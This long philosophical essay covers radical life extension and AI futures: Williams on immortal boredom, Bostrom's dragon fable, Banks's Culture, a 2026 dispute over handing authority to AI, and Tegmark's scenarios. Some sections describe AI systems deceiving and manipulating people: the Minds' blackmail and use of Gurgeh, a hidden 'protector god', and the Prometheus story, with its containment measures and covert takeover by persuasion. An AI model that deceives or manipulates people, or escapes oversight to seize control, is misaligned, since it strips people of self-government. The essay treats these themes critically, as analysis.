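Three evenings, or even fifty years of Bach, are far shorter than eternity. But Williams claims that boredom is unavoidable, so Fischer only has to show that it need not happen. It is harder to say whether repeatable pleasures can replace categorical desires. Plenty of people would be glad to hear the partita again if they were going to be alive anyway, but wouldn't consider it a reason to be alive. Fischer thinks that such pleasures can supply a reason, perhaps with help from religious experience. Goose liver alone seems a weak reason to live another thousand years, but many such pleasures, shared with other people, are a stronger one.

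On the other half of the dilemma, Fischer points out that people already expect their characters to change. Someone who thrives on the excitement of Manhattan may foresee wanting to live somewhere warm, quiet and safe in old age, and would not rather die than become that person. Such a change is acceptable if it comes from reflecting on one's own experience, but not if it comes from brainwashing. This is convincing for a single change of this kind, but over a thousand years the changes add up. Each version of a person might welcome the next, even though the first would find nothing to care about in the last. Still, that is not obviously a reason to refuse the next change.

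### How much one singer can prove

Elina's boredom has many possible causes besides her age. Other people forced the elixir on her as a girl, and since then she has had to hide her past and change her name, and has outlived everyone she knew. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) distinguishes desires for one's own experiences from desires about other people, such as wanting one's child to enjoy something. Elina has had about twenty children and, in her own words, "never bothered much" with them. We can therefore learn little from her case about someone who lives mainly for others, or who has friends equally old.

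Čapek also decided that she would be bored. A real 337-year-old singer who had lost interest in life would be some evidence about long lives, but an invented one shows only that such a life is imaginable. That possibility challenges the view that more life is better whatever it contains. It can't establish that every endless life must go bad, because that claim needs an argument that covers every case, and a single coherent story about a contented immortal would count against it.

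Čapek seems to have understood this. A year earlier, George Bernard Shaw had published *Back to Methuselah*, a series of plays in which people need to live for three centuries to cope with modern life. Čapek denied that he was replying to Shaw and wrote, as Hogan quotes him, that "on both sides, unfortunately, actual experience is lacking". *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) similarly proposes that neither Williams nor his opponents have firm grounds for their claims.

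Gorman defends a more modest version of Williams's conclusion. Some people with special psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The bet is much riskier for someone who could never die than for Elina, who can die by not drinking the elixir. But this is harder than it sounds, because she spends a long time both bored with life and frightened of death.

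### A hundred thousand people a day

In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005), a dragon demands ten thousand people every evening. It eats some at once and locks others in its mountain, where they wither for months or years. Warriors, priests and chemists fail to hurt it, so people meet its demand by sending the old, who in this world are as healthy as the young. Over the centuries the dragon grows, and the tribute rises to eighty thousand. The king builds a railway to the mountain, with a train every twenty minutes, and hires registrars to track whose turn it is and comforters to travel with the passengers. This takes up a seventh of the economy.

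Eventually a researcher finds a material that can pierce a dragon scale, and a group of engineers and scientists asks the king for money to build a missile. The king is busy with a tiger that has killed one farmer. His army kills all 163 tigers in the jungle, and then he leaves to deal with rattlesnakes. By now the dragon demands a hundred thousand people a day, and the king is paying for a second railway track. At a public hearing, his adviser on morality argues that the finitude of life is a blessing. A small boy says that the dragon is bad and that he wants his granny back, and the crowd takes the boy's side.

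The missile takes twelve years to build. In that time the dragon eats a hundred thousand people a day, about 438 million in all. On the last evening the same boy, now a junior clerk, begs the king to stop a train carrying his father and a thousand others. The king refuses, for fear of disturbing the dragon. The missile hits, the dragon dies, and the king asks why they started so late.

A week before the launch, the chief scientist tells the king that everything is ready. The dragon kills 100,000 people a day, so launching at once would save 700,000 people. A miss would set the project back by about four years, and 4 × 365 × 100,000 = 146 million people would die in that time. The king orders another week of checks. On these figures, he is right if the checks reduce the chance of a miss by more than 700,000 ÷ 146,000,000, or about half a percentage point. The scene contains a good argument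 for caution, although Bostrom's moral is urgency.

Bostrom spells out most of the correspondences with ageing at the end of the fable, and the others are easy to fill in.

| In the fable | In the real world |
|---|---|
| The dragon | Ageing |
| Death on arrival, or a slow end inside the mountain | Sudden death, or years of illness |
| The railway, its staff and a seventh of the economy | Health care and pensions; a seventh was the share of the economy that the United States spent on health care |
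| Orators who defend the dragon | "Deathist" writers who counsel acceptance of death |
| The tiger and the rattlesnakes | Smaller dangers that get more attention |
| The morality adviser | Critics of life extension such as the bioethicist Leon Kass, whose phrases Bostrom borrowed |
| The material that pierces a scale | The first convincing proof that a treatment could work |
| The missile | A large public programme to halt ageing |
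| The last train | People who die just before the treatment arrives |

Bostrom thought the real world had reached a point in the fable between the lone sage's first prediction of the dragon's death and the discovery of the new material. In a straw poll at a gerontology congress, most participants had called it probable or "not improbable" that researchers would comprehensively rejuvenate middle-aged mice within ten to twenty years, but nobody had done so twenty years later.

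The dragon's final daily toll matches Bostrom's estimate of deaths from ageing, which was about 70 a minute. That makes 70 × 60 × 24 = 100,800 a day, or about 37 million a year, roughly two-thirds of all deaths in the world at the time. About 60 million people now die each year, or some 164,000 a day. If ageing still accounts for two-thirds of them, it kills about 110,000 people a day, roughly a tenth more than the dragon did. The two-thirds share is uncertain because doctors seldom record ageing as the cause of death, and somebody has to decide how much of a stroke at 75 to blame on it. A share of one-half would give 82,000 deaths a day, and three-quarters would give 123,000.

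### What the dragon leaves out

Bostrom argues that the people in the fable have compelling moral reasons to get rid of the dragon, and that our situation is "closely analogous and ethically isomorphic" to theirs. He concludes that we have compelling moral reasons to get rid of ageing. Hardly anyone will dispute the first premise, but people who accept ageing deny the second, and the story does not prove it.

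The fable is much more useful for exposing bad arguments. If people should accept ageing because it is natural, or because it keeps the population down, then the king should have left the dragon alone for the same reasons. Anyone who rejects those reasons in the fable but accepts them for ageing has to explain the difference. Bostrom is also right that people come to accept what they cannot change, and may go on accepting it after they become able to change it.

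But making ageing a dragon settles several things in advance. A dragon is a separate creature, and killing it leaves people exactly as they were, whereas ageing is something that bodies do, and stopping it means altering the people. The dragon's victims are also in perfect health, which makes every death an obvious robbery. Many people who die of old age have been ill for years, and Bostrom agrees that adding years of sickness would be pointless. The argument is for longer healthy lives. And the dragon's defenders get no good lines. The morality adviser talks pompous nonsense, and there is no Bernard Williams at the hearing to ask what the survivors will be doing in a thousand years. (Bostrom took up that question much later, in the book *Deep Utopia*.)

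Williams's argument is about living forever, so it does not quite apply to people who never age but can still die in accidents. If each of them had a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying every year, they would live for another thousand years on average, about three times as long as Elina lived.

Overpopulation is a serious problem for the people in the fable, who often have a dozen children and no longer lose a hundred thousand people a day. In the real world, 40 million fewer deaths a year would mean roughly two billion more people after fifty years if births stayed the same. Bostrom suggests that people might have children later and less often, use technology more efficiently, or colonize space. This answer is weak, but few people who worry about overpopulation would refuse to treat cancer because of it. A better version of the objection is that the old can stay on a full planet only if fewer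 children are born, and a world with hardly any children would have lost something even if everybody in it was healthy.

Inequality is the issue the fable addresses least. The dragon's death benefits rich and poor alike, but a treatment comes in doses, and somebody has to decide who gets them. Čapek wrote a scene about this problem, which Janáček left out of the opera. Elina faints, and the other characters argue about the formula. In Hogan's account of the debate, Elina's descendant Albert Gregor wants it for her family. Vitek, a lawyer's assistant and an expert on the French Revolution, wants everyone to have three hundred years, including a century for work and another for wisdom. Gregor answers that most people would spend them as filing clerks or knitting stockings. An elderly count would sell the elixir in portions of ten years. Jaroslav Prus, one of the litigants, wants ten or twenty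 thousand supermen to form "an aristocracy of the everlasting". The objection to Prus is that the strong would choose themselves and then pass life on only to one another.

Prus's plan also shows how long lives could entrench power. At present even the worst ruler eventually dies. In the fable even the king must eventually take his turn with the dragon, so the dragon is the one certain limit on his reign. When it dies, the crowd shouts "Long live the king!", apparently without considering that he might now rule indefinitely. Bostrom avoids the problem by having made the king humble and wise by then. He also replies that social orders exist for the benefit of people, and that it is generally good for people if somebody saves their lives. That is true, but life under an immortal tyrant might be an exception. Where rulers respect term limits, these would deal with the problem with far less harm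 than a hundred thousand deaths a day.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord designed a check on objections of this kind in *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006). They suspect that much of the opposition to human enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Part of their evidence is a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with good service, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had, and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with poor service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. Some customers may have kept poor service because they had arranged their lives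 around power cuts, but Bostrom and Ord say further experiments have ruled out many rival explanations of the bias.

Their test works on anything that can go up or down by degrees:

1. Ask whether an increase would have bad consequences overall.
2. If so, ask whether a decrease would have good ones.
3. If a decrease would be bad too, explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it.
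4. If no good explanation turns up, suspect status quo bias.

The reason for the third step is that most points on a curve are not peaks. If a quantity could take many values, it would be a coincidence if its current value were better than any nearby value.

Suppose someone thinks that ten more years of healthy life would be bad for the world because of crowding, pension costs and boredom. Ten fewer years would reduce all three, yet hardly anyone would welcome a shorter life. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government under Kass's chairmanship, came close to applying the test to its own position. According to Bostrom and Ord, the council asked whether people should undo some of the past century's gains in lifespan if living too long makes life less worthwhile. It answered that it would not favour this, but that it did not consider the present lifespan ideal either.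 It then dropped the subject without explaining why longer and shorter lives would both be worse.

One way to meet the challenge is to argue that evolution has already found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart in relation to the body. This doesn't work well for lifespan, because evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which may not be what makes lives go well. Another is to argue that change would be too disruptive, which may be a good enough reason for Americans to keep measuring in feet and pounds. Longer lives would require new pension rules and new kinds of career, but most of that disruption would happen only once, while the benefit of the extra years would continue. A better answer is that leaving things alone is prudent when the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains, and a society that greatly extended the lives of its rulers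 might not be able to undo the mistake.

Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, is supposed to take all these answers into account. Applied to lifespan, it begins with a pollutant that threatens to shorten healthy lives by ten years. A safe treatment slows ageing just enough to cancel the effect, and most people would say that everyone should take it. Years later the pollutant disappears, and the treatment will now give people ten extra years. If it would be absurd for them to take up heavy smoking to keep their lives at the old length, then the longer lives are worth having, and the treatment would have been worth taking without the pollutant.

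But shortening lives can feel wrong for a reason unrelated to the best length of a life. It looks like killing people, and someone may refuse to do that while still believing that a world of shorter lives would be no worse. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test does not settle such moral objections, since it concerns only consequences. A fairer question about lifespan would compare a society where people have always lived to 70 with one where they have always lived to 80, so that nobody is taking years away in either.

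The test can also be used against some objections about inequality. If it would be bad for only the rich to live ten years longer, would it be good for them to die ten years earlier? Most people would say no, and Bostrom and Ord similarly ask whether the world would be better if nobody had expensive AIDS drugs until everyone could have them. But many people would say yes about dictators. Their worry about entrenched power then passes the test, because they do think it would help if dictators died earlier.

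The test is weakest for changes as large as the one in the fable. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. Someone can prefer ninety healthy years to eighty and still think a thousand would be too many, without any bias towards the status quo. One could repeat the test at ninety, a hundred and so on, and ask them which length is best. According to Hogan, Elina's answer is that people can live to 100 or 130 before life loses its meaning. Čapek thought sixty years "adequate and good enough", but life expectancy at birth in Czechoslovakia was then about 48, so even he was asking for an increase.

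## Kind machines in charge: Iain M. Banks's Culture

The Culture is an imaginary civilisation in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. It combines robot rule with enhanced humans. Superintelligent machines called Minds run nearly everything, and the people they look after are healthier and cleverer than we are and usually live for 350 to 400 years, a little longer than Čapek's Elina Makropulos. Banks thought of the Culture as a utopia and its people as free.

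### Life in the Culture

Banks describes the Culture in *A few notes on The Culture*, an essay that the novelist Ken MacLeod posted to an internet newsgroup for him in 1994. The Culture is nine thousand years old and has thirty trillion people, most of whom live on Orbitals, spinning rings about three million kilometres across. Banks estimates that the matter in one Earth-sized planet would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with room for perhaps 50 billion people. That comes to 75 trillion, more than twice the Culture's population, so nobody has to compete for land. Factories run themselves, with computers too simple to be conscious, and human work has become a kind of hobby.

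Almost everyone in the Culture carries altered genes. People can switch off pain, recover from wounds that would kill us, and release drugs into their own blood by thinking about it. They can also change sex over the course of a year. Banks admits this is partly wish-fulfilment, but he finds a political use for some of it. If the Culture treated one sex worse than the other, people would gradually change to the better-treated sex, and the resulting imbalance would be evidence of the unequal treatment. If most people spent their days drugged, that would be a sign that something was wrong with ordinary life.

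People in the Culture usually spend about three centuries in a body that seems to be in its mid-twenties, then age and die. They consider it bad manners to pretend that death is unnatural. But some choose to live for ever or have their personalities copied into machines. Others go into storage and wake only when something interesting is happening, which is one way to deal with the tedium that Bernard Williams feared.

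By convention, each person gives birth to one child. Since people live for about 375 years, roughly one person in twenty would be under eighteen, compared with nearly three in ten in the world today. Banks accepts that long lives mean a society with few children, a drawback that Bostrom's fable of the dragon plays down.

Anyone in the Culture can call a vote on anything at any time, and everyone affected by the result, human or machine, can take part. The Hub, the AI at the centre of an Orbital, usually carries out the decision, while people take turns as something like liaison officers. There are no laws, but people who behave badly stop getting invited to parties, and a murderer is given a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to make sure they don't kill again. The starships, each of which has a Mind as its brain, are less democratic. Banks writes that even the most arrogant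 ships "at least pretend to listen" if their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

### Why Banks thought people would be free

Banks argues that empires can't hold together for long in space. A government can surround a rebellious town on a planet, but a ship or habitat that makes its own air and food can leave, and a government that destroys it loses whatever it produced. He expects ships and habitats to govern themselves, while the people inside each one cooperate closely because their lives depend on the same machinery. He calls this "socialism within, anarchy without".

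This is a decent reason to expect that nobody will rule the entire Culture, but it gives passengers much less protection from the Mind that runs their ship. The vacuum that makes a ship hard to rule from outside also stops the people on board from walking out, and the Mind controls their air.

In Banks's account, the passengers depend on the character of the Minds, which don't need human labour and so have no reason to exploit anyone. The AIs that design new AIs make them want to live, to experience things and to understand them, and Banks thinks such a mind would enjoy variety. He considers a machine that fills the universe with copies of itself and asks, "where is the fun in that?" He says an AI would find the idea mad and, worse, boring.

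A mind gets bored only if it cares about novelty, and somebody has to make it care, so Banks is assuming that the Culture solved the alignment problem thousands of years before the stories begin. He half admits this when he says that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with us, and that a few of the Culture's own AIs turn out badly and have to choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile. He also says that his humans seem to show no real greed, stupidity or bigotry, and that our own species may never manage anything similar.

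As a forecast, the Culture rests on very large assumptions, but these matter much less if we treat it as a thought experiment. Most objections to machine rule are that the machines would be cruel or make terrible mistakes. Banks largely removes both problems, so readers can find out whether they still object.

### How the Minds used Gurgeh

*The Player of Games* (1988), the second Culture novel, is the best place to try this. Jernau Gurgeh, one of the Culture's finest game players, is bored. Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, invites him to visit the Empire of Azad, a cruel and militaristic state that picks its emperor through a vast and complicated game. While Gurgeh hesitates, a bad-tempered drone called Mawhrin-Skel tempts him to cheat in a match at home and records him agreeing to it. The drone then threatens his reputation, one of the few things a blackmailer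 can threaten in a society with no poverty and no police. It will tell everyone unless Gurgeh accepts the mission and uses it to get the drone its old job back.

Gurgeh goes, proves exceptionally good at the game, and eventually plays the emperor, who sees that he is losing, tries to kill everybody present, and dies. Another drone, which has accompanied Gurgeh throughout, then explains that Special Circumstances, Contact's espionage branch, had used him to bring down the Empire. On the last page the reader learns that this drone and the blackmailer are the same machine.

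The rulers in this story are kind and competent by most standards. The Empire, which tortured people for entertainment, falls without an invasion, and Gurgeh comes home alive, having played the best games of his life. Yet most readers will feel that somebody has wronged him, and it is hard to explain why by its consequences. He lost the chance to decide whether to take on the mission knowing its real purpose.

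One view is that people in the Culture are pets. Banks says that humans on a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The hero of *Consider Phlebas* fights for the Culture's enemies because he objects to a society that machines run. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, says that the Minds govern and calls the Culture a liberal utopia with dark places. The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom supports this view. He argues that a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. On that theory, the goodness of the Minds does not affect whether people are free under them.

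The opposite view is that people in the Culture are free in every way that matters. They have no boss, no landlord and hardly any illness, and they can call a referendum at short notice. A voter in a country of fifty million voters gives up very little influence by letting a Mind run things, and gains three centuries of youth. I think this view is right about individuals but overlooks that voters together can dismiss a government. Banks explains how a Hub carries out a vote, but not what people could do if it refused.

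Others would say that consent matters most, or at least the power to leave. Nearly everybody in the Culture was born there and never chose to join, so this argument depends mostly on whether they can leave. Groups can, and some have. When the Culture voted on whether to fight a war against the Idirans, a religious empire, its ships and habitats voted separately, and those that opposed the war declared themselves neutral. Many never rejoined. Individuals can leave too, but they lose access to the Culture's technology, and Contact monitors them so that they don't start their new lives with too great an advantage.

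Leaving is no use to someone who wants to stay and have people in charge. It was also no use to Gurgeh, who didn't know that there was anything to leave. An open door protects people only from what they can find out about, so even a kind ruler would have to be honest as well. (Two of the kind machine rulers imagined by the physicist Max Tegmark differ on this very point, since one rules openly and the other hides.)

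Readers can't judge from the novels how often the Minds behave like this, because most of the plots happen at the Culture's borders. Utopias have little conflict, so Banks sends his characters to places with more of it. He warns that Contact is tiny and "no more typifies its host than an armed service does a peaceful state". Readers therefore see a lot of spying and very little everyday life on an Orbital, and they don't learn whether the referenda ever overrule a Mind on something it cares about. *Look to Windward* (2000) is partly an exception, since much of it takes place on an Orbital, but its plot still originates outside the Culture. The Culture has meddled in another society and set off a civil war that killed billions, so its competence has limits as well.

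### Nothing left to do

Gurgeh is bored at the start of the novel because he has beaten nearly everyone and nothing depends on the next game. His boredom has little to do with who is in charge. Banks saw that this would be a general problem. People "hate to feel useless", he wrote, and the Culture's humans would find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty, so Contact's good works let them feel "vicariously useful". It has to be vicarious because very few of them work for Contact, and its ships could manage without those who do.

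Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what would be left for people to do in a "solved world", where technology has gone about as far as it can and people govern themselves well. The book is partly fiction. A professor called Bostrom gives a week of lectures, students interrupt him, and the set reading includes the letters of a fox who wants to improve life in the forest. In another story, a rich man leaves his fortune to a portable heater, and the people who manage the money have to work out what would be good for the heater.

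Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people still have plenty to do in their spare time. In deep redundancy, machines and other technology make many spare-time activities unnecessary too. People have little practical reason to go to the gym if a drug makes them just as fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into their brains. Software that knows their tastes better than they do can do their shopping. A robot may even be better than parents at looking after their children.

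People in a solved world could also alter their own minds, so nobody would have to feel bored. This changes Williams's argument about Elina, because she could effectively treat her indifference. Bostrom therefore separates feeling bored from having a boring life. Someone who has arranged to be fascinated for ever by counting blades of grass isn't bored, but we may still think their life has gone wrong.

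His reply to deep redundancy has several parts. Pleasure would survive, and he thinks people dismiss its value too readily. It could be pleasure in beauty, knowledge and love. People could also pursue activities for their own sake. If they wanted goals, they could adopt artificial ones, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so having a machine put it there wouldn't help. Finally, people's ties to one another and to their traditions sometimes require a particular person to act, as when a friend wants a song from you and not a better one from a machine.

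That last layer seems much stronger than the artificial goals, because the friend's wish is real, not invented to keep you busy. A grander kind of meaning, a purpose that comes from outside your own life and fills most of it, is harder to supply, though religion could still offer it to believers.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the problem is smaller than it looks. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He enjoys getting better at video games, or faster at cycling up a mountain, and it doesn't bother him that somebody else is much better. He expects meaning to come mostly from relationships.

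This deals with being outperformed, but not with being unnecessary. The two are different, since few parents are the best in the world and their children need them anyway. In *Handing over humanity*, the biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) raises the second worry about optimistic AI futures in general. Teslo finds "scarcely any satisfying answer" to how people might remain useful to one another, and worries that even their relationships would be uncertain. Bostrom's example of the friend who wants a song is a partial answer, but it fails if the friend comes to prefer the machine's company, which is the fear that Cave and Dihal call alienation. Such worries may partly explain why descriptions of utopia tend to put readers off, as the writer Holden Karnofsky has noticed.

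### The Culture in Amodei's essay

Some people who run AI companies are fond of the Culture. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it the best picture of a future with human-level AI. Elon Musk named two of SpaceX's landing platforms after ships in *The Player of Games*. According to Language Log's *The future of AI*, he told an audience in 2024 that AI would probably bring about Banks's "space socialism".

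Amodei's essay ends with the same novel, a space opera, although he warns earlier against "sci-fi baggage", which makes readers take serious claims less seriously. The essay describes what might go right in the five to ten years after the arrival of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He hopes that most diseases will be defeated, billions of people will escape poverty, and democracy will revive. People mostly stay in charge. For example, he wants AI to make the courts fairer, but says he isn't suggesting that it replace judges.

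In Amodei's retelling, Gurgeh, a man from the Culture, visits a brutal empire and beats its emperor at a game in which each player's strategy reflects a philosophy. Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy". He argues that fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy win in real life too, because they are hard to argue against and because millions of small decisions in their favour add up. He may be right, but the novel isn't evidence for it, because Banks chose the outcome. Amodei also leaves out the blackmail, the spies and the Minds. Gurgeh's own side tricked him into going, which makes his story an odd illustration of autonomy.

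The philosopher Joseph Heath (2017) gives a less cheerful explanation of the Culture's success in *Why the Culture Wins*. He recalls a friend's comparison with street dogs, which revert to the same general type within a few generations whatever breed they started from. He argues that the Culture wins because it is very good at spreading, and a way of life can spread without being the best one for the people who live it. Continuations' *machina deus* is harsher and sees "a deep longing for a submission to gods" in Amodei's essay, partly because the essay ends with the Culture. That criticism goes too far, given how long the essay spends on democracy and individual rights.

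But one passage comes close to Banks. Amodei writes that once AI can do every job cheaply, we will need a new economic system. One possibility he raises is that AI systems run the economy and give people resources according to what the AIs think "makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement he says would ultimately derive from human values. He doesn't recommend this, and he says all the options he lists have plenty of possible problems. Still, it would put machines in charge of distributing resources, which is a large part of what governments do.

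Amodei's later essays are mostly about danger. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) imagines the country of geniuses as a problem for a national security adviser, who must ask whether it is hostile, who might misuse it, and what it will do to everyone's jobs. Amodei also worries that AI systems learn from a lot of science fiction about machines that rebel, and might come to expect themselves to rebel too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, chiefly because AI was starting to build the next generation of AI. Slowing down would also give society time to decide how to use the technology. The sequel in November proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, but rejected a complete pause.

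### The dispute of November 2026

The argument about kind machine rule reached the news that same month. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. People who hold this view often cite self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. If AI can also prevent disasters and cure diseases better than any person, they say, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

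Mills attributed similar views to Amodei, quoting several of his past remarks. In February, Amodei had said of safety-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills also cited the passage about an economy run by AI, but noted that Amodei expected "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people would make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

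Leaders of rival companies had already spoken up for human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Musk, by contrast, has long expected people to end up "like pet Labradors", though he also supports connecting brains to computers so that people can keep up with AI.

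Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, for Newsweek, that Amodei compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy. He said that even if a dictator could make decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its story.

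The reply distinguishes governing from doing a job. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Amodei called handing over government "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. Altman had also used the words "terrible idea" about a gradual handover earlier that month. Amodei complained that some rivals repeat slogans about human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed about the slogans.

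The distinction is a good answer to the argument from self-driving cars. Everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and we can count them. We can't measure governments the same way, because people disagree about what a government should achieve, and much of politics is about settling that disagreement. So a perfect safety record would not show that an AI ought to rule. His remark about safety-critical decisions fits the distinction well enough, but the passage about distributing resources does not. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

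It is also hard to stop AI from taking over government if it is given enough separate jobs. If AI drafted the budget, forecast its effects and wrote the only explanation that ministers had time to read, it would in effect run the treasury, even though nobody had handed it over. Castro quotes Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, which could happen even if they kept voting.

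Some people openly defend a handover. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided we were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that we could ever be sure of this, and asks when most of humanity would have consented. Banks doesn't help with either question, saying only that the Culture's formation was more troubled than its later conduct suggests and that the story is too complicated to tell.

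Many others expect humans to hand control to AI but don't want it to happen. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, calls this the industry's "silent consensus". In a lecture that The Harvard Crimson covered in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026), Ball said people share this view because they think the handover is inevitable, not good, and he urged the audience to reject the consensus.

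In early December, Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that Amodei's denial matched his other public statements, but thought that this settled very little. Mowshowitz wrote that the AI companies know people don't want a handover, and that none of them has a better plan for what happens after they build superintelligence. Mowshowitz knew of only one alternative that wasn't at least as bad as a handover, which was not to build superintelligence.

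## Twelve short scenarios and one detailed world: Tegmark and Hanson

The argument about a handover mostly offered a choice between letting superintelligent machines take charge and not building them. In *Life 3.0*, published nine years earlier, Tegmark (2017) describes twelve ways the next ten thousand years might go, most of them in a few pages. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. *The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), describes a single future in which copies of human minds do nearly all the work. It covers that world in detail, including its cooling pipes and swear words.

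### The Omega Team

Tegmark opens the book with a short story. The Omega Team, a group inside a technology company, has secretly built Prometheus, an AI that is worse than people at many things but very good at programming AI systems. They start it at nine on a Friday morning. By ten it has produced a slightly better version of itself, and by two in the afternoon the fifth version has astonished them. That night the tenth version starts earning money by doing small online tasks for Amazon customers who think people are doing them. The Omegas double their money every eight hours, until they are making about a million dollars a day and can't make more without attracting attention.

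The Omegas are afraid that Prometheus will escape, so they keep it off the internet and, after every task, wipe the memory of the programs it writes. They have it make animated films rather than computer games, because games would have to run unconfined on customers' machines. Within three months the films bring in more than $100 million a day. The Omegas then hire engineers and give them research reports by Prometheus, pretending that colleagues at other sites wrote the reports. New companies, all secretly owned by the Omegas, start selling better batteries, solar panels and medicines.

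The Omegas next launch free news channels, which first win people's trust and then start to persuade them. Voters elect parties that favour seven popular policies, including democracy, tax cuts and open borders. Together, these policies weaken every rival power. An alliance of Omega companies gradually takes over the work of governments. Tegmark ends the story there, without revealing what the Omegas want.

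A few people take over the world in this story, and Prometheus obeys them. The story is therefore closer to the "robotic and corporate dominance" on Havens's paperback than to a robot revolt. Most people's lives improve, and they vote for the changes, but they don't know who is governing them. Like Gurgeh in Banks's novel, they can't object to the plan because it is hidden from them.

Whether the story works as a forecast depends on how fast Prometheus improves. In a later chapter, Tegmark explains that this depends on whether each improvement needs only new software, which might take minutes, or new hardware, which might take years. He gave the Omegas plenty of spare hardware. The speed also depends on cost. If an AI needed a million dollars' worth of computing to do an hour of human-level work, its makers would keep paying programmers. The AI can take over its own improvement only when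 it becomes much cheaper than the programmers.

The secrecy is harder to believe. The Omegas run a film studio, a news empire and a worldwide network of shell companies for years, and no government, rival or disgruntled employee exposes them. Tegmark's story depends on this secrecy because a government that found out would try to shut the team down or steal its code.

### The twelve outcomes

The Omega story could lead to at least three of the book's twelve outcomes. If the Omegas work out how to make Prometheus want people to flourish and then hand over control, it could become a "benevolent dictator". If it then hides itself and erases people's memories of it, it becomes a "protector god". If the Omegas never let it out, it is an "enslaved god".

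*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises all twelve scenarios in a sentence or two each. The table below sorts them by the two pictures this report began with, robot rule and enhanced humans, and counts the replacement of people by machines as robot rule.

| Outcome | Superintelligence? | Who is in control | Do people survive, and are they content? | Which picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes, many | Machines, which respect property rights | Yes; some thrive and others live in squalor | Both |
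| Benevolent dictator | Yes | One AI, openly | Yes; most approve, but many find life pointless | Robot rule |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | People | Yes; content, with a guaranteed income | Enhancement |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | People, but an AI stops them building a rival to it | Yes; contentment is up to them | Neither |
| Protector god | Yes | One AI, secretly | Yes; mostly happy, and they feel in control | Robot rule |
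| Enslaved god | Yes | Whoever controls the AI | Yes; anything from bliss to brutal oppression | Neither |
| Conquerors | Yes | AI | No | Robot rule |
| Descendants | Yes | AIs that replace people | No, but they die out proud of their successors | Robot rule |
| Zookeeper | Yes | AI | Some survive, unhappily | Robot rule |
| 1984 | No | A human surveillance state | Yes, under constant watch | Neither |
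| Reversion | No | People | Yes, without modern technology | Neither |
| Self-destruction | No | Nobody | No | Neither |

Machines rule or replace people in six of Tegmark's twelve scenarios. Enhancement is central to only two, and in one of those, the libertarian utopia, machines are also in charge. The other five fit neither category, though the gatekeeper scenario is borderline because its world includes cyborgs and its AI could overpower anybody. The AI uses that power for only one purpose.

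Tegmark presents the first six scenarios so that each fixes a fault in an earlier one. In the libertarian utopia, people, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live side by side, and the only law protects property, so someone could legally torture an uploaded copy of an enemy. The benevolent dictator, an AI, prevents this. It divides the Earth into sectors for learning, parties, religion and so on, and makes everyone wear a bracelet that can watch, sedate or execute them. Many people come to feel that nothing they do matters, because the AI has already made every discovery and will give them anything they ask for.

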